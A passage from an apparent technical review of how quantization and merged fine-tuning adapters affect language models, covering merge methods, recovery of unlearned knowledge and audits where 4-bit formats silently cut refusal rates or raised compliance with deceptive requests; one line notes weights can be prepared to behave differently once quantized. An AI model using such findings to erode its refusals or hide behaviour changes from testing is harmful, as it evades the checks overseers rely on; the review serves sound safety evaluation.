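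Researchers also disagree about when recovery happens. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that quantization does not restore knowledge once unlearning has badly damaged both forgotten and retained knowledge. Jailbreak prompts and worked examples in the prompt also failed, and only brief fine-tuning reliably restored the knowledge. Their experiments with Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B included up to 100 consecutive unlearning requests.

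This can't be a general rule, because Mishra and Mehreen's model had lost nearly all its retained knowledge and still recovered at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues' NPO model without a safeguard also partly recovered, from zero to 25.4 on forgotten news and 27.9 on retained news. Recovery may depend on the total size of the weight change. A long series of requests can move the weights so far that rounding doesn't undo the change.

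Like unlearning, refusal training often leaves the model with the knowledge it declines to share. Quantization could plausibly cause a similar failure here, but unlearning is an unusually severe test because it uses penalties and tiny learning rates.

### Rounding a QLoRA merge into a second format

A QLoRA user may merge the adapter into the dequantized base and then convert the result, W4 + D, to another 4-bit format, such as a GGUF type. Most of W4's values fall between the new grid's values, so small updates should survive on average in this case too. Weights that NF4 stores as exactly zero are an exception, because zero is on most grids. These make up about 9% of normally distributed weights in blocks of 64.

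The drawback is that quantizing the model again adds a second rounding error to E. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the combined error is about 1.4 times either one, so NF4's typical error would rise from 9% of a typical weight to about 13%. The adapter may have corrected some of the first error during training, but the second is introduced after training.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *QA-LoRA*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They trained QLoRA adapters on LLaMA models, added them to the quantized base and rounded the result with GPTQ in groups of 32. The table shows the models' MMLU scores, in per cent, after training on FLAN v2; guessing would score 25%.

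| Model | Original, 16 bits | QLoRA before GPTQ | After GPTQ, 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 34.6 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 58.2 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 46.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 54.3 |

At 4 bits, the 7B model lost 2.9 points and the larger ones lost 0.4 or less. Across five training datasets, the 7B model lost between 0.9 and 3.1 points and the 13B model between 0.2 and 0.6. At 2 bits, every model in the table fell below its original score.

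GPTQ also lowers the original model's scores, so both models have to be quantized to judge how much of the fine-tuning gain remains. Xu and colleagues did this for the 7B model on a set of commonsense tests, with an adapter trained on other data. QLoRA raised the average score from 58.3% to 62.0%. After GPTQ at 4 bits, the original model scored 57.0% and the fine-tuned model 59.8%. The gain shrank from 3.7 points to 2.8, so about three quarters of it remained.

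That is far better than the 15% that the NVFP4 version of Llama 3.1 8B kept on Banking77 when plain rounding put it back on its own grid. The off-grid base probably helped, but GPTQ may have helped too, since it also kept most of the gain in one on-grid test.

When a QLoRA model has to end up in 4 bits, the base and format determine how far the result is from the trained model, W4 + D. The table gives typical differences per weight, again assuming an update of 0.0001, even steps of 0.004 and independent errors in the two formats.

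| What the developer rounds | Target format | Difference from W4 + D | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| W4 + D | Same as in training | The whole update is missing | 0.0001 |
| W + D | Same as in training | Random scatter around the update | 0.0006 |
| W4 + D | Another 4-bit format | A new rounding error | 0.0012 |
| W + D | Another 4-bit format | The new error minus the old one | 0.0016 |

The smallest difference does the most harm because it consists of everything the adapter learned. The other differences are larger but mostly cancel out within a layer, although Masud and Shefa's shuffles show that such errors can still shift a behaviour.

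The second row looks like the best option for a developer who can get the original weights. Rounding W in the training format recreates W4, the base the adapter was trained on, so rounding W + D in that format gives W4 plus, on average, D. The result should be closer to the trained model than W + D rounded in another 4-bit format, and it keeps the update, unlike W4 + D rounded back to W4's grid. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to have compared all four options.

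## Training methods whose merge survives quantization

Requantizing a merged model can cause errors because the weights are rounded after training, when the adapter can no longer adjust to the rounding. Several methods avoid this by learning only changes that the 4-bit format can store, or by also rounding the weights during training.

In a typical 4-bit integer format, each stored weight is

w = a·q + b,

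where q is the weight's own code, and a and b are a scale and an offset shared by a group of weights. A merge can write the adapter into the offsets, the codes or the scales. It can also round the whole sum W + D, provided that training used the same rounding.

The four-weight block from earlier shows how much freedom each option leaves. Its codes are 2, −4, 7 and −1, its scale is 0.0071 and its offset is zero. The ideal update adds 0.0007 to the first weight, subtracts 0.0024 from the second and leaves the other two unchanged.

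### Writing only the offsets

Xu and colleagues proposed QA-LoRA as an alternative to rounding merged QLoRA weights with GPTQ. QA-LoRA gives every weight in a group the same update c, so the merge replaces the group's offset b with b + c and leaves the codes and scales unchanged.

To learn such an update, QA-LoRA adds up the inputs in each group before passing them to the adapter. For one output and one group,

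Σ(a·qᵢ + b)xᵢ + c·Σxᵢ = Σ(a·qᵢ + b + c)xᵢ.

The left side is the layer during training, a 4-bit layer plus an adapter that receives only the summed input, and the right side is the merged layer. The two are equal for every input, so the merge is exact as long as the file stores the new offset precisely. GGUF's 4-bit K type keeps its group offsets in 6 bits, so it would round them.

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and groups of 32, the adapter receives 128 sums. At rank 16, A holds 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536, while B stays the same size.

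The drawback is that the weights in a group can't move independently. In the example, adding 0.0007 to all four weights corrects the first but moves the other three away from their targets. Xu and colleagues also considered one offset for all the weights that feed an output, but this would limit D to rank 1, and they found that it reduced accuracy significantly. Smaller groups give the adapter more freedom but require storing more offsets.

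Xu and colleagues report that QA-LoRA performed about as well on MMLU as QLoRA with its adapter kept separate. They also report that it beat QLoRA models quantized with GPTQ, by a wider margin at lower precision. But the method needs a quantization format with offsets, so it doesn't work with NF4, MXFP4 or NVFP4.

### Moving the codes by whole steps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoTA-QAF*, change the codes themselves. Every entry of A and B has to be −1, 0 or 1, so every entry of BA is a whole number between −r and r. If an entry is larger in size than a threshold ω, the code moves one step in that direction:

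q′ = q + sign(BA) where |BA| > ω, and q′ = q elsewhere.

At rank 3 with a threshold of 1, for example, an entry of 2 raises a code from 9 to 10. The merge is integer addition, so nothing needs rounding, although the software must keep codes between 0 and 15. The method also averages what the threshold leaves over and adds the average to the offset.

Ordinary gradient steps are too small to train entries that can take only three values. Instead, each training step selects the entries with the largest gradients and moves each by 1 in the direction that should lower the loss. The selected share starts at 5% and falls to 0.01%.

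Raising the first code in the example from 2 to 3, one whole step, changes the weight by 0.0071, which is ten times the ideal update. The method therefore can't set individual weights precisely and has to get the layer's output right by choosing which weights to move. Rounding an off-grid base also moves a few weights by whole steps, but which ones move is down to chance.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with QA-LoRA and with an ordinary 16-bit adapter used alongside the quantized base. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B in per cent. The MMLU scores are from models trained on Alpaca, and the other scores are from models trained on the task being tested. The ViGGO dataset pairs sentences about video games with structured descriptions.

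| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | SQL | ViGGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, separate adapter | 81.8 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| 4 bits, QA-LoRA | 81.8 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 85.4 |
| 4 bits, LoTA-QAF | 81.8 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 2 bits, separate adapter | 56.2 | 67.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| 2 bits, QA-LoRA | 53.2 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| 2 bits, LoTA-QAF | 57.0 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

The 4-bit MMLU scores are not very informative, because the quantized model also scored 81.8% before fine-tuning. On the three tasks the model was trained for, the separate adapter scored 3 to 6 points higher than the exact merge at 4 bits. Requiring an exact merge can therefore reduce accuracy by limiting what the adapter learns. The results don't include an ordinary adapter that was merged and then requantized, which is what a developer who needs a single 4-bit file would otherwise use.

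*Low-Rank Ternary Adaptation for Fine-Tuning Transformers* (Manolache, Li and van Gemert, 2026) describes a related method for models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The method multiplies each weight by −1, 0 or 1, which flips its sign, sets it to zero or leaves it unchanged. The result is always one of the three allowed values, so the merge is exact. The paper reports better results than with QLoRA adapters merged and rounded to the same precision. The method cannot change a weight that is already zero.

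### Training only the scales

MXFP4 and NVFP4 have no offsets, so each weight is just a code times a scale. Scale-QLoRA, from Li and colleagues, freezes the codes and learns a low-rank correction with one entry for each block's scale. If ΔS is that correction, the weight used in training is

w = round(a + ΔS)·q,

where the rounding gives the nearest scale that the format can store. The merge writes that same rounded scale into the file and copies the codes. The merged weights are identical to the trained ones, bit for bit.

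Changing a block's scale makes all its weights grow or shrink by the same percentage. In the example, a 5% larger scale moves the first weight from 0.0143 to 0.0150, as intended. But it moves the second only from −0.0286 to −0.0300, short of its target of −0.0310. It also raises the third from 0.0500 to 0.0525, although that weight should stay the same. A weight whose code is zero can't change.

The scales need rounding during training too. When Li and colleagues trained unrounded scales and rounded them only at the merge, accuracy fell by 27.5 points. Accuracy also fell when the merge used a different grid from training. An adapter trained for NVFP4 scales lost 13.0 points on Banking77 and 8.2 points on AG News, a news-sorting task, when they merged it with MXFP4's power-of-two scales.

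Training can be unstable, because an error in one scale affects every weight in its block. With a learning rate of 0.0002, a model scored 92.4% on Banking77 but only 18.6% on CLINC150, another set of user requests to classify. With a rate of 0.00005, the Banking77 score was 82.0%. To deal with this instability, Li and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data, and reached 89.6% on Banking77 and 76.0% on CLINC150.

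Freezing the codes also saves storage, because fine-tuned versions of a model can share one copy of the codes, which make up about 90% of the file. In the team's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, four versions sharing a copy took a third of the space of four separately merged models.

### Passing gradients through the rounding

The remaining methods put no special structure on the adapter. They compute the loss on the rounded sum,

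W′ = Q(W + D),

so that training uses the weights that will go into the file. The difficulty is the gradient. A tiny change in D usually leaves W′ exactly as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the adapter would learn nothing.

The straight-through estimator avoids this problem. It rounds as usual when computing the model's output, but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left its input unchanged.

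Suppose a weight starts at 0.012 on a grid with steps of 0.004, and its best value is 0.015. The loss is half the squared distance between the rounded weight and 0.015, so the gradient is the rounded weight minus 0.015. With a learning rate of 0.3, training proceeds as follows.

| Step | Update d | Weight plus d | Rounded weight | Gradient | Change to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0120 | 0.012 | −0.003 | +0.0009 |
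| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0129 | 0.012 | −0.003 | +0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0138 | 0.012 | −0.003 | +0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0147 | 0.016 | +0.001 | −0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0144 | 0.016 | +0.001 | −0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.0021 | 0.0141 | 0.016 | +0.001 | −0.0003 |
| 7 | 0.0018 | 0.0138 | 0.012 | −0.003 | +0.0009 |

The update builds up over three steps without changing the rounded weight, then pushes the weight past the midpoint at 0.014. The weight now overshoots, so d shrinks until the weight falls back. The cycle then repeats, with three steps at 0.016 for every one at 0.012, for an average of exactly 0.015.

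The finished file can hold only one of the two values. In a real layer, though, training can adjust other weights to compensate for the remaining error, because the loss includes it. Ordinary LoRA training can't do this when the rounding comes afterward.

### L4Q and the cost of rounding every weight

*L4Q* (Jeon, Kim and Kim, 2024) applies this estimator to integer formats. It starts from the original 16-bit weights, so the adapter has no earlier rounding error to repair, and it trains the scales and offsets together with A and B. A weight outside the format's range is clipped to the nearest end and contributes no gradient to the adapter, so L4Q starts with a scale wide enough for the largest weights.

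L4Q needs the gradient for every entry of the weight matrix, which ordinary LoRA does not compute. It calculates this gradient one layer at a time and discards it immediately. Jeon and colleagues report memory use close to LoRA's, compared with about 80 GB for full quantization-aware training of a 7-billion-parameter model. L4Q still loses much of QLoRA's memory saving because it must keep the original weights in 16 bits. They also report higher accuracy than methods that quantize first and fine-tune afterwards, particularly at 3 and 4 bits.

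Li and colleagues adapted the approach to MXFP4 and NVFP4 and compared it with Scale-QLoRA. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Spider tests how well a model writes database queries.

| Model and task | Base | Ordinary adapter, separate | Scale-QLoRA, merged | Rounded sum, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Banking77 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLINC150 | 60.1 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
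| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 62.4 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, Banking77 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, CLINC150 | 67.5 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Spider | 40.4 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 76.0 |

Merging changed each method's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Both methods also came close to the ordinary adapter on the classification tasks, so the constraints reduced accuracy much less here than in the LoTA-QAF comparison. The Spider scores vary too much between runs to rank the methods. Over seven runs each with the Llama model, Scale-QLoRA averaged 69.9% and the rounded sum 69.4%.

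Scale-QLoRA was cheaper to train. Rounding every weight at every step made training 3.9 times as expensive per step on the Llama model.

### Merge-aware fine-tuning of Nemotron

Sandha and colleagues used the rounded sum for the small update to NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 described earlier. They call the method merge-aware fine-tuning. They kept all of NVIDIA's scales, so their releases differ from NVIDIA's files only in the stored values of the adapted weights. They also reproduced the rounding that the serving software applies outside the weights.

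Rounding during training doesn't guarantee that an update reaches the file. In a first attempt on the mixed FP8 and NVFP4 release, the team used one learning rate for all formats. After 80 steps, the stored weights had moved about a tenth as far as in the team's best runs, and no 4-bit code had changed by step 105, when the team stopped the run. The gradients kept adding to A and B, but the total stayed far below the threshold.

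Changing the 4-bit codes would have required a learning rate around a hundred times higher, so the team left those layers frozen. They trained the FP8 layers at four times the usual learning rate and also trained some layers that NVIDIA stores in BF16. The table shows the final scores on four coding benchmarks, in per cent.

| Benchmark | BF16 base | BF16 fine-tuned | Mixed-format base | Mixed-format fine-tuned |
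|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.1 | 72.3 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepSWE | 24.7 | 27.4 | 18.2 | 21.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 30.2 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 30.2 |

No score on the six tests of general ability fell by more than 0.8 points. Most of the base scores come from NVIDIA. In the team's set-up, the BF16 base scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench. Measured against that score, the largest gain is 5.8 points instead of 8.4.

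In the earlier comparison, merging kept 34% of the norm of each adapter, merge-aware and ordinary. Yet the model with the ordinary adapter only matched the base on Terminal-Bench and scored slightly below it on SWE-bench Verified, at 70.5%. When it declared a task complete, it was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the base and 75.5% for the merge-aware model. The advantage of merge-aware training was that the part of the update that survived merging had been trained to work by itself.

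Sandha and colleagues conclude that the ordinary adapter lost most of its gain once served, although they didn't score it before merging. Their choice of checkpoint may also have exaggerated the gap between the ordinary and merge-aware adapters. They tested four merge-aware checkpoints on part of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and released the one that solved the most tasks, then merged the ordinary adapter from the same training step without comparing its other checkpoints. They didn't use SWE-bench Verified to choose the checkpoint, and the gap on that benchmark was 1.8 points. They chose the mixed-format model's checkpoint by how far the weights had moved, before running any tests, and that model gained 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench.

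The technique is becoming easier to use. Sandha and colleagues note that Axolotl, an open-source training program, added a version of it for NVFP4 models in 2026.

### When someone rounds the model again

A merge is exact only for a specific format and set of rounding rules. Developers who train on a rounded sum sometimes save W + D in 16 bits and leave the quantization to another tool, which may round differently from the method used in training.

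Li and colleagues compared six NVFP4 versions of one merged Llama model, made with five codebases. No two were identical, but the differences were mostly harmless. The most harmful rule among the tools they tested, which Hugging Face applies when loading a model, lowered Banking77 accuracy from 92.6% to 91.6%. In a separate experiment on Banking77, a rule that always rounds towards zero reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 0%, but the team found no deployment tool that applies this rule to 4-bit weights.

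It is safer to write the 4-bit file once, using the rounding rule used in training. Software that reads the stored codes then loads exactly the trained weights, as Li and colleagues confirmed by comparing the files byte by byte. But if a third party later converts that file to another format, such as a GGUF type, the conversion rounds every block again, and none of these methods protects against that.

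### Serving the adapter without merging

The simplest way to avoid a lossy merge is to keep the adapter separate, which also lets one copy of the base model work with many adapters.

The main drawback of keeping the adapter separate is speed. Li and colleagues measured a 24% slowdown in text generation. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap, with merged models running 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast as models with a separate adapter. The speedup comes from removing the adapter, so other exact merges should offer a similar one. The slowdown depends heavily on the software and on how many requests the server handles at once, so neither result gives a general figure.

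A separate adapter can also fail without anyone noticing. In an earlier Nemotron experiment by Sandha and colleagues, the vLLM serving program left out 80 of the 232 matrices the adapter covered and reported no error. BF16 arithmetic can also weaken the adapter's contribution when its updates are very small. Anyone serving a safety adapter this way should compare the served model's outputs with those of the model in the training software.

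### Choosing scales that preserve the update

Delta-aware quantization works on a model that has already been fine-tuned, whereas all the merging methods so far have to be in place before training starts. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and the quantizer can store only whole numbers. A quantizer that minimizes squared error will always round to 5, which erases the update but gives an error of only 0.09. Rounding to 6 would keep the update's direction, but the error would be 0.49.

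DAQ therefore judges each possible scale by what remains of the update:

Q(W_tuned) − W_base, compared with W_tuned − W_base.

One version of the method counts how many weights still move in the right direction. The other calculates the cosine similarity between the two changes. Either way, the search needs both sets of weights but no sample text or further training.

To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to talk in a distinctive style and then quantized it to FP8. They rated style and general ability from 0 to 2. The table shows the results with blocks of 128 weights. Each range covers three searches over different sets of scales.

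| Model | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, 16 bits | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| Ordinary FP8 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| FP8, smallest squared error | 0.26–0.52 | 1.53–1.57 |
| FP8, best match in direction of change | 1.57–1.72 | 1.38–1.40 |
| FP8, highest cosine | 1.55–1.65 | 1.46–1.52 |

Minimizing the error almost returned the model to its original style, while DAQ restored most or all of the new style. This fits the on-grid case described earlier, in which the closest low-precision copy of a fine-tuned model is its base. DeepSeek released V3 in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted those weights to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so the base probably lay on or very near the FP8 grid. Choosing a different scale moves the grid, so the base weights fall between its values and small updates can change which value a weight rounds to.

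DAQ's measures don't reliably predict behaviour, so a developer using it still has to test the quantized model. Of the three searches that counted directions, the one that preserved the most directions (82%) had the lowest style score. In Masud and Shefa's panda experiment, two quantizers preserved nearly all of the update along its own direction, yet one strengthened the learned preference and the other weakened it. The evidence for DAQ comes from one model, one style and an 8-bit format, so its value at 4 bits is unknown.

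### Would refusal survive?

None of these studies measured refusal or trained a model on preferences. Xu and colleagues trained on instruction data and tested knowledge and reasoning, as did Jeon and colleagues. Chen and colleagues added maths, SQL and structured text, Li and colleagues tested classification, SQL and code, and Sandha and colleagues mainly tested coding. The style experiment by Yu and colleagues is the closest to alignment training, because they taught the model how to respond and scored that separately from its general ability.

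The merges work the same way for any task. If the stored weights match the trained ones, the model should refuse the same requests before and after merging, apart from differences in the serving software. However, a restricted adapter may not learn to refuse as well as an ordinary one. QA-LoRA and LoTA-QAF lost several points on tasks that required new learning, and it is unclear whether refusal is as demanding.

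DPO would need care because it compares the model in training with a frozen reference. If the trained model used rounded weights and the reference used the 16-bit originals, the loss would count rounding errors as changes in behaviour. Sandha and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their training, where a penalty keeps the model's reasoning close to the base model's. Both models use the same rounding, so they are identical before the first update. DPO could be set up the same way.

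An exact merge also preserves faults from training. When Li and colleagues repeated their Scale-QLoRA run for DeepSeek on the Spider test, accuracy was 51.8% instead of 70.2%, and an exact merge would reproduce either model. If an aligned model refuses too many harmless requests, or the 4-bit base has weakened its refusals on subjects the training data don't cover, the merged model will have the same faults. Correcting them requires more training or a separate repair after quantization.

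## What audits find about refusal and helpfulness after quantization

The most direct way to measure how rounding affects refusal is to test a finished chat model before and after quantizing it, with no further training. There is no adapter, so the weights change only by the rounding error E. This isolates rounding from fine-tuning, as long as the software, prompts and judge stay the same. Reported results at 4 bits range from a 68-point fall in refusal to a slight rise.

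### Quality scores that miss lost refusals

Kadadekar examined whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests on quantized models, as people often do. The study covers six models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each has six or seven GGUF versions, ranging from 16 or 8 bits down to roughly 2. All six also have a 4-bit GPTQ version and five have a 4-bit AWQ version, for a total of 51 combinations of model and format.

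For each combination, about 735 prompts tested quality through tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. The main scores were BERTScore (how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer), ROUGE-L (overlapping word sequences) and a coherence score. Another 468 or so prompts tested safety, including harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreak attempts, questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and questions that invite social stereotypes (BBQ).

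Kadadekar labelled a combination "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine combinations met this definition. Mistral 7B in the Q2_K format just missed it because its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
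| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who looked only at quality could have approved every model in this table. Kadadekar also found no rule for predicting safety from quality. In each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Some of these signs are probably noise, since each correlation is based on only a few versions of one model, so the ten combinations in the table are better evidence.

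Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report a similar problem in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They used a different kind of quantization, rounding the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a conversation. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Multiple-choice safety tests can miss lost refusals. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested Llama 3.1 8B alongside a version altered to stop refusing. On open-ended requests, 93.1% of the original's replies were safe, compared with 63.3% of the altered version's. Both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, so the altered version could still identify which answers were safe.

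These audits concern side effects of ordinary quantization, but people can also deliberately prepare weights that behave differently once quantized.

### AWQ and GPTQ compared with GGUF

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models in Kadadekar's study were hidden-danger cases, compared with two of the 40 GGUF models, both of which were quantized below 4 bits. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals. Of the 11 models, only the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B appear to have avoided a serious problem.

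The next table gives the largest change in refusal for each format, in either direction, according to a judge model.

| Format | Models compared | Largest change in refusal, points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 |

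Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in about 4 bits, so precision alone can't explain the contrast. The rounding method might explain it, but the software also differed. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which presents the same 51 combinations, the GGUF models ran in Ollama, a program for running models locally, while the AWQ and GPTQ models ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The baselines were also GGUF models, so each AWQ or GPTQ comparison changed both the software and the format. Programs can wrap the same prompt in different templates or add different system prompts, and a system prompt alone can change refusal substantially, as it did for Llama 2 70B on XSTest.

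The rise in quality for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, is another reason for caution. Rounding discards information, so it is unlikely to have caused an eight-point improvement. AWQ and GPTQ also round in different ways, yet BERTScore rose by almost the same amount with both. Something the two runs shared, such as a prompt template or a typical reply length, would explain that better. It could also explain some of the lost refusals.

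In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 16 bits and in NF4, using Transformers for both. Its refusal rate on AdvBench was 0.4 points lower in NF4. This shows that 4-bit rounding need not make this model stop refusing, but it doesn't disprove Kadadekar's result, because NF4 is a different format from AWQ and GPTQ. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers with the same prompts would show how much of the AWQ and GPTQ effect comes from the software. Kadadekar already loaded those originals in Transformers for a separate experiment, so the test should take little extra work.

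The number of prompts is a smaller concern. The refusal changes in the first table are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each rate was measured on 220 prompts. A 12.3-point fall would be a net loss of 27 refusals, which is hard to attribute to chance. The changes among the higher GGUF formats are much less certain, since 2.7 points is only six prompts. All the prompts were single-turn and in English, and no model was larger than the 7-billion-parameter class.

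Kadadekar's two tables measure refusal differently. The first appears to use phrase matching, which Banterhearts lists as a primary measure, and the second uses a judge. The first table shows a fall of 68.2 points for one GPTQ model, while the judge's scores show no change above 51.4 points for that format. The largest change in the judge's scores for Q3_K_S is 8.2 points, so the Llama model in that format would not reach the ten-point threshold by that measure. Both measures show large losses under AWQ and GPTQ.

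The first judge was Gemma 3 12B, an open model. Its agreement with the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was 91.1% on AdvBench but only 73.8% on TruthfulQA. Sonnet was stricter about replies that put harmful content behind a disclaimer. Kadadekar reports that the second judge's labels changed none of the ten classifications. No person checked the labels, so the two judges could share a mistake.

### Internal measurements and changes in wording

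Kadadekar also looked for an internal sign that a model had lost refusals, using the six 16-bit originals and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. None of four measurements worked:

- **Uncertainty about the first token of a reply** changed about as much in the hidden-danger models as in the others.
- **The refusal direction**, a pattern of activity linked to whether a model refuses, hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every quantized model, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
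- **Changes in the model's confidence** were unrelated to the loss of refusals.
- **Rounding error in safety-related neurons**, those that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, was 1.39 times as large as in other neurons. But the ratio was no higher in the hidden-danger models.

Seventeen models are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Still, a developer couldn't have used any of these measurements to decide which models needed a safety test.

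The wording of refusals was more informative. Models that lost refusals tended to make the remaining ones longer and to open them in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten models in the first table and placed 23 of the 45 models under test in a low-risk group. The features and cut-offs came from the same data, so the score may work less well on other data. It also requires replies to harmful prompts, so a developer who has them has already done much of a safety test.

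If quantization makes the wording of refusals more varied, phrase matching against a fixed list will miss more of them, and the measured refusal rate will fall even if the model declines as often as before.

### Smaller shifts on harmful requests

Most other audits find much smaller changes at 4 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with AWQ and two less common methods, QUIK and QuIP#. QUIK leaves the most influential parts of the weights unrounded. QuIP# transforms the weights to smooth out extreme values, then rounds them in groups. The team filtered an existing set of requests down to 1,067 that a model would likely decline. A judge model then classed the replies as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

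Neither AWQ nor QUIK was consistently safer. QUIK left Llama's share of safe replies unchanged but lowered Mistral's by 8.4 points, while AWQ lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7. QuIP# lowered the share by 8.6 points for Llama and 5.3 for Mistral. By comparison, refusal fell by 15.9 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version of a Mistral 7B model.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that four ordinary chat models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families all refused slightly more often after NF4 quantization. Refusal rates on 313 clearly forbidden requests rose by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, or at most 11 prompts. The share of replies that a grader scored as harmful stayed the same or fell by up to 1.6 points.

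Abbas and colleagues also used NF4, on eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Refusal of AdvBench requests fell significantly in four and rose significantly in none. The largest fall was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2 1.7B, while three others changed by one point or less. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied both precision and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. According to Abbas and colleagues, it found that standard 4-bit quantization made little difference to safety for most models and that temperature mattered more.

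The results for Qwen3 4B are more mixed. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested the model in 16 bits, in two plain integer formats (INT8 and INT4) and with AWQ. Each test used 300 prompts, each preceded by five worked examples. With INT4, the share of deceptive requests the model carried out rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with INT4 but fell to 11.0% with AWQ.

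With 300 prompts, the 11-point rise in deception is probably real. The SORRY-Bench changes are small enough to be due to chance, at least if the two versions are treated as separate samples. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how many labels changed.

The table collects results on harmful requests for models quantized to 4 bits. A fall in refusals and a rise in fulfilled requests both mean the model complies more.

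| Audit | Model | Format | Measure | Change, points | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | Refusal | −68.2 | Complies more |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Refusal | −22.7 | Complies more |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | Safe replies | −3.6 | Less safe |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | QUIK | Safe replies | +0.2 | About the same |
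| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | QUIK | Safe replies | −8.4 | Less safe |
| Abbas and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | Refusal | −0.4 | About the same |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2 1.7B | NF4 | Refusal | −18.5 | Complies more |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | NF4 | Refusal | +2.2 | Refuses more |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | NF4 | Refusal | +3.5 | Refuses more |
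| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | INT4 | Deceptive requests fulfilled | +11.0 | Complies more |
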